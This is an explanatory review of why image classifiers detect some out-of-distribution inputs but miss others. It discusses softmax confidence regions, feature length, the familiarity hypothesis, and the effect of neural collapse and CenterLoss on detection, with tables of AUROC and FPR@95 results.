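Unseen classes from the training domain remained difficult to detect. The main results give an average Mahalanobis FPR@95 of 70.1% without the teacher and 59.1% with it, while the results for individual datasets average 68.4% and 63.2%. The rate fell from 40.6% to 26.4% for colon tissue but did not improve for rocks or kidney tissue. *Beyond the Class Subspace* attributes the remaining errors to overlapping features, since the new classes look similar to the training images. The results for cats and dogs make this plausible, but measuring how much of the overlap is real would require a detector trained on both the known and the withheld classes.

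## Why are many unfamiliar inputs still detected?

If feature collapse were complete, no score computed from the features or logits could exceed an AUROC of 0.5. Ordinary softmax networks usually do much better. Pearce and colleagues collected earlier results and found that softmax confidence had an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.99 across many datasets and architectures. Methods designed to capture uncertainty typically improved on this by only 0.01 to 0.05.

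ResNet-18 networks were also each trained on one of five collections of small images (handwritten digits, clothing, house numbers, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and tested on the other four. Softmax entropy detected the unfamiliar images with an average AUROC of 0.884. This requires an average total variation distance of at least 0.52 between the ID and OOD features, so on average less than half of each distribution can have overlapped with the other.

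Some OOD images may still have collapsed onto a single class, since this may not show up in an AUROC computed over all ID classes at once. But softmax entropy would then achieve a high AUROC only if the network were less certain about that class than about the others, which is unlikely to explain good results on so many datasets.

Pearce and colleagues give two reasons why softmax confidence can detect many unfamiliar inputs. Training arranges the classes so that softmax confidence is low in a large part of feature space, and deep networks compute features that most unfamiliar images lack.

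### A large region of low confidence

Softmax confidence detects an OOD image if its features fall where confidence is lower than for nearly all ID images. With two classes and w₁ = −w₂, this region is a strip along the decision boundary. Suppose the two classes lie on opposite sides of the boundary, and the distance of their features from it has mean 4 and standard deviation 1. Then 95% of ID images are more than 2.36 units from the boundary, and a threshold that accepts those images rejects any image closer than that. The strip extends indefinitely along the boundary, which leaves a lot of room for OOD images. A density detector can also reject images on the far side of a class, where softmax confidence stays high.

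With more classes, the size of the region depends on how the weight vectors are arranged. In the arrangement that Pearce and colleagues call optimal, the biases are zero, the weight vectors are equally long and evenly spread, and each class forms a tight cluster in the direction of its own weight vector. This is almost the same pattern as neural collapse. Evenly spread vectors add up to zero, which determines the angle θ between any two of them. For K vectors of length c,

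0 = ‖Σ_i w_i‖² = Kc² + K(K − 1)c² cos θ

so cos θ = −1/(K − 1). The angle is 120 degrees for three classes and about 96 degrees for ten.

This arrangement provably minimises cross-entropy with a penalty on large weights, if the network can place the classes freely at a fixed distance from the origin. Under further assumptions, it also maximises an approximation to the low-confidence region. Trained networks came fairly close to it, with small biases and weight vectors that were similar in length and roughly evenly spread, although related classes, such as breeds of dog, had more similar vectors.

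Pearce and colleagues tested whether the arrangement of the last layer's weight vectors matters by training LeNet networks on three classes of handwritten digits, with Fashion-MNIST clothing images as the OOD data. Some networks learned these vectors. In others, the researchers froze the vectors in different arrangements and trained the remaining layers. AUROC was high only when the vectors were learned or frozen in the optimal arrangement. Differences in classification accuracy cannot explain this result, because every network classified about 99.5% of the digits correctly.

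A poor arrangement of the weight vectors can even make the network more confident about a less typical input. For example, three classes could have weight vectors (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (1, 0). The features (1, 0) point along the third vector and get a confidence of 0.67. The features (0.9, −0.44) have almost the same length but point 26 degrees away from that vector, and get a confidence of 0.70.

### Features that most unfamiliar inputs lack

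A good arrangement of classes does not help detect OOD inputs that the network maps inside the classes or beyond them. Pearce and colleagues show this with two networks, each trained on three classes. One learned to classify digits and mapped clothing to the low-confidence region between the classes. The other learned to classify points on a plane. It arranged its classes just as well but was highly confident about points far from the training data.

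Their explanation is that the digit network acts as a filter. A convolutional filter responds most strongly to a patch of the image that matches its weights. Clothing contains few of the strokes that distinguish one digit from another, so most filters respond weakly, and those that do respond form unusual combinations. Both effects lower the confidence, because each logit (ignoring the bias) is

w_i · h(x) = ‖w_i‖ ‖h(x)‖ cos θ_i

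where θ_i is the angle between the features and the weight vector of class i. Shortening the features brings all the logits closer together, much as a higher temperature does, but only for that input.

In a classifier with three evenly spread weight vectors of length 1, features that point along one of the vectors give a confidence of 0.99999 at length 8, 0.91 at length 2, and 0.69 at length 1. Features of length 8 that point midway between two classes give a confidence of 0.5, so an OOD input whose features are not short can also be detected if it combines them in an unusual way.

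Pearce and colleagues condense the two effects into one approximate formula for the confidence:

1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(−‖h(x)‖ (1/(K − 1) + cos θ)))

Here θ is the smallest angle between the features and any weight vector, and the weight vectors have length 1. The formula is exact when the features point along a weight vector, but it can give far too high a confidence between classes. For the features midway between two classes, it gives 0.9993, while the softmax gives 0.5. It correctly shows that shorter or less well-aligned features lower the confidence, but its values are unreliable.

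In the ResNet-18 networks, OOD features tended to be shorter and less aligned with the weight vectors. The filtering may also get stronger with depth. When Pearce and colleagues added layers to a network trained on images of digits or clothing, its accuracy soon stopped rising, but its AUROC for detecting images from the other dataset kept improving.

They also tested a digit classifier on random patterns. They reduced the digits to 9 × 9 black-and-white images and sampled 2²⁷ (about 134 million) of the 2⁸¹ possible patterns. The patterns the network classified most confidently were noisy but had recognisable traces of the digits it assigned them to. This supports the idea of a filter, but the filter can fail when patterns that are not digits have enough of the right features to get high confidence, as these did.

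### Why two-dimensional examples can mislead

People often illustrate overconfidence with points on a plane, as in the second network. Pearce and colleagues argue that such examples fail because they are so simple. Two input numbers contain no strokes or textures to extract and nothing to filter out, so the features are little more than a transformed copy of the input.

The most obvious way to make an outlier in two-dimensional data is to move a training point further from the origin, which leads a ReLU network to extrapolate confidently. Doing the same to a photograph only makes it brighter. Unfamiliar photographs usually differ from the training images in what they show, not in scale.

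This is a good reason not to infer the behaviour of image networks from plots of the plane. High confidence is still possible within the permitted range of pixel values, since Hein and colleagues searched for images that produce it and found them. Pearce and colleagues limit their claims to images that nobody has altered to fool the network.

### How much of the remaining error is due to overlap?

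Pearce and colleagues compared softmax entropy with feature density to find out why detection is not perfect. These are the AUROCs for the ResNet-18 networks, each averaged over the other four collections:

| Training data | Softmax entropy | Feature density |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.963 | 0.995 |
| Clothing | 0.887 | 0.985 |
| House numbers | 0.909 | 0.932 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.857 | 0.893 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.806 | 0.825 |
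| Average | 0.884 | 0.926 |

Density can reject images whose features lie beyond the classes as well as those between them. The paper therefore attributes the average gain of 0.042 from using density to softmax errors, which occur either because the softmax extrapolates or because it also gives ambiguous training images low confidence. It attributes the remaining error of 0.074 to overlapping features and concludes that overlap causes more of the error than extrapolation does.

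The 0.074 figure is better read as an upper limit on the error from overlap, because a different detector might separate features that the density model does not. Pearce and colleagues tuned the density model extensively, which makes a poor fit less likely, but they chose its settings by how well it detected the OOD images, which would not be possible for a detector in use.

Ambiguous ID images can account for a large part of the softmax error. Mukhoti and colleagues included ambiguous digits in their training data and measured an AUROC of about 0.84 when using softmax entropy to distinguish digits from clothing. With ordinary digits, Pearce and colleagues obtained about 0.94. A network should have low confidence on ambiguous digits, but this makes OOD images harder to distinguish by their low confidence.

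Networks with broader training did much better. Pearce and colleagues took an EfficientNet, another convolutional network, already trained on ImageNet, and fine-tuned it on satellite photographs, cancer tissue, pets, flowers or bean leaves. When they tested each version on the other four collections, density averaged an AUROC of 1.000 after rounding and softmax entropy averaged 0.995, so overlap had practically disappeared. The earlier training may explain much of the improvement, but the architecture was also different, and satellite photographs differ from flowers much more than CIFAR-100 images differ from CIFAR-10 images.

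### Detecting what is missing

A network can detect an unfamiliar object without having any feature that represents it. *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) proposes that detectors based on the logits do this by responding to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. Shorter feature vectors fit this account because they mean that fewer features are strongly active.

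For example, a classifier of cats, aeroplanes and trucks could reject a photograph of a fork because it shows no fur, wings or wheels. It might give a spoon exactly the same features as the fork and still reject both. Similarly, the input (0, 100) in the earlier linear example was detectable because the one coordinate the network used was zero.

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports that as inputs become more unusual and lack familiar features, predictions often drift towards a constant. This constant is close to the best prediction a network could make without seeing the input. With cross-entropy, the best constant prediction is the frequency of each class in the training data. For equal numbers of cats, aeroplanes and trucks, that is a probability of 1/3 each.

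In tests on eight image and text datasets, with convolutional networks and transformers, predictions were closer to the constant when the test set was more unusual. Unusualness was measured by how well a small classifier, trained separately for each test set, could distinguish it from the training data. Networks trained with two other losses showed the same pattern.

To explain the drift, Kang and colleagues measured the signals inside networks trained on digits and CIFAR-10 as they rotated the test images or added noise. In the later layers, less of each signal lay in the directions that the next layer's weights respond to most strongly. The signal therefore shrank from layer to layer, and the biases, which do not depend on the input, came to dominate the output. When they set the signal at a late layer to zero, the output was close to the best constant.

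Suppose all biases are zero, so the cat photograph's logits of 4, 0 and 1 come entirely from its features. An input whose feature vector points in the same direction but is a quarter as long has logits of 1, 0 and 0.25, so the classifier's confidence is 0.54 instead of 0.94. If the feature vector has length zero, the confidence is 1/3.

Drifting towards a constant prediction lowers the confidence only if that prediction is uncertain. If 80% of the training images were cats, the best constant prediction would be "cat" with a probability of 0.8, and a completely unfamiliar image would get a confidence near 0.8.

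The evidence is also more limited for new classes than for familiar classes in an unfamiliar form. Kang and colleagues assume that the correct labels follow the same rule as in training, and their test sets include corrupted photographs and sketches of known objects. They report that the drift does not occur for adversarial inputs, which are altered to mislead the network, and they do not yet know exactly when the drift can be relied on.

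### Unfamiliar inputs with familiar features

A dog has fur, legs and a face, so all three accounts predict trouble for a classifier whose only animal is the cat:

- On the account of Pearce and colleagues, the features that identify cats respond strongly and in a familiar combination, so the confidence is high.
- On the familiarity hypothesis, few familiar features are missing, so the detector accepts the dog.
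- On the account of Kang and colleagues, the signal does not shrink on its way through the network, so the output does not drift towards the constant.

Li and colleagues found that detection was barely better than chance in this case. The three accounts are therefore consistent with feature collapse, and they predict which unfamiliar inputs should be most prone to it.

They differ on an image that combines features of two classes, such as a cat sitting on a truck. If both sets of features are strongly active, the feature vector is long and points somewhere between the two classes. Softmax confidence should then be low, but a score based only on the length of the feature vector would not flag the image, and there would be little drift towards the constant. A photograph of a cat beside a fork is harder to detect. If no feature responds to the fork, the features are much the same as for a photograph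 of the cat alone, so the fork is missed.

In one example from Pearce and colleagues, only the choice of training classes seems to affect whether unfamiliar inputs are detected. They trained a network on three classes of clothing, including ankle boots, and tested it on handwritten digits. The network consistently classified the digits as ankle boots with high confidence, and the digits' features resembled those of the boots. They attribute this to overlap rather than extrapolation. Digits look nothing like boots to a person, so people cannot always predict from appearance which unfamiliar inputs have the features a network relies on.

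More often, the risk probably does increase with visible similarity. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for networks' tendency to mistake new classes for similar training classes with high confidence. It groups new classes by their distance from the training classes in a tree of labels, so tests can separate near cases, like dogs and cats, from distant ones. An average over mostly distant cases can make a detector look reliable even if it fails on nearly every near one.

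### Do tighter classes help?

If OOD images tend to fall between the classes, they should be easier to detect when each class is more compact. In the two-class example, reducing the standard deviation from 1 to 0.5 widens the low-confidence strip from 2.36 to 3.18 units on each side of the boundary. Neural collapse might therefore help, because it shrinks each class towards its mean.

Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, report that stronger neural collapse is associated with better out-of-distribution detection. They trained networks on a hundred ImageNet classes and used the energy score to test detection on eight other image collections. Across the layers of a VGG-17, stronger collapse was associated with lower detection error (correlation 0.77). They also cite a finding by Haas and colleagues that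 dividing each feature vector by its length induces neural collapse and better separates in-distribution from out-of-distribution images.

Their method adds a projector, two frozen layers placed between the feature extractor and the classifier. Its weights have the evenly spread arrangement found in neural collapse, and it scales its output to length 1. An extra term in the loss keeps the feature extractor itself from collapsing. These are the results for several versions of the VGG-17, where a lower spread means more compact classes relative to the distances between them:

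| Version | Spread within classes | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|
| Full method, wider projector | 0.320 | 69.7% |
| Full method, one-layer projector | 0.375 | 87.4% |
| Full method | 0.393 | 65.1% |
| Trainable projector | 0.498 | 74.0% |
| No scaling to length 1 | 0.579 | 68.9% |
| Ordinary VGG-17 | 0.766 | 94.9% |
| Full method, measured before the projector | 2.175 | 87.6% |

The full method detects unfamiliar inputs much better than the ordinary network, whose energy score was no better than chance, but class compactness does not fully explain the results. The one-layer projector produced slightly tighter classes than the full method but detected unfamiliar inputs less well, with an FPR@95 of 87.4% compared with the full method's 65.1%. In a small vision transformer, the full method improved the FPR@95 from 90.2% to 83.2% even though its classes were less compact than the ordinary network's.

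The full method's result changes from 87.6% at the first stage, before the projector, to 65.1% at the last stage, after it. The projector must cause this change by making existing differences between features easier to detect with the energy score. It computes its output from the features alone, so it cannot reduce overlap by separating images that already have the same features.

Comparisons that change one component are more informative. Freezing the projector in the evenly spread arrangement lowered the FPR@95 from 74.0% to 65.1%, but it also lowered the classification error from 15.1% to 12.6%, so the network may just have learned better features. Scaling the output to length 1 lowered the FPR@95 from 68.9% to 65.1% and left the classification error almost unchanged, which is clearer evidence of a benefit, though the benefit is smaller. However, the scaling also limits the size of the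 logits, which directly affects the energy score.

### A result in the other direction

Ray finds that tighter classes make detection worse. The experiment uses a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with or without CenterLoss, an additional penalty on the distance between an image's features and the centre of its class. The detector combines Mahalanobis distance, similarity to the nearest class mean and softmax entropy. The AUROCs were:

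| OOD images | With CenterLoss | Without CenterLoss |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.916 | 0.937 |
| CIFAR-100, 50 classes | 0.896 | 0.908 |
| Random noise | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Average | 0.937 | 0.948 |

A small network learns how to combine the three scores, and Ray trains it on CIFAR-10 images, random noise and 5,000 house numbers from SVHN. The test uses different house numbers, but the detector has already seen images of that kind. Both versions had the same calibration, so the calibration does not by itself favour either one. However, two of the three test sets measure the detection of known kinds of OOD image. CIFAR-100 is the only test set left out of the calibration, and the difference between the versions there was 0.012.

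Ray also tested calibration with noise alone, but only with CenterLoss. The AUROC on SVHN was 0.922, slightly higher than when the calibration included SVHN. The paper's text reports a fall to 0.891, but the table lists that figure for CIFAR-100. No experiment left out both CenterLoss and SVHN calibration, so the calibration may change the size of the effect.

A more serious weakness is that the comparison uses only one run of each version. Ray repeated the training with CenterLoss using five random seeds, and the average AUROC ranged from 0.921 to 0.945, with a standard deviation of 0.0085. A difference of 0.012 between two single runs could therefore easily be chance. On CIFAR-100, the five runs had a mean of 0.893 and a standard deviation of 0.004, so the single run without CenterLoss was almost four standard deviations above the mean. This makes the CIFAR-100 result, which is also the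 least affected by the calibration, the most convincing one, but confirming it would require repeated runs without CenterLoss.

### Where do the OOD features go when the classes tighten?

Ray and Harun et al. use different networks, data and scores, so both may be right. Clustering the features of each training class more tightly also does not determine what happens to the features of other images.

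Suppose that dogs in the two-class example lie on the cats' side of the boundary, with a mean distance of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. The cats have a mean distance of 4. When the cats' standard deviation is also 1, a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images accepts 74% of the dogs. Training then halves the cats' standard deviation, and three things could happen to the dogs:

- If their features stay where they were, the detector accepts only 43% of them.
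- If the network pulls them towards the centre of the cats as strongly as it pulls the cats, their mean distance becomes 3.5 and their standard deviation 0.5. The detector still accepts 74%.
- If it pulls them in further, to a mean distance of 3.9 with the same standard deviation of 0.5, the detector accepts 93%.

The cats are equally compact in all three cases. Neither cross-entropy nor a penalty such as CenterLoss contains a term for dogs, so the loss does not determine which case occurs. That depends on how the network's response to cats carries over to dogs. Dogs share features with cats, which makes the second and third cases more likely for dogs than for forks.
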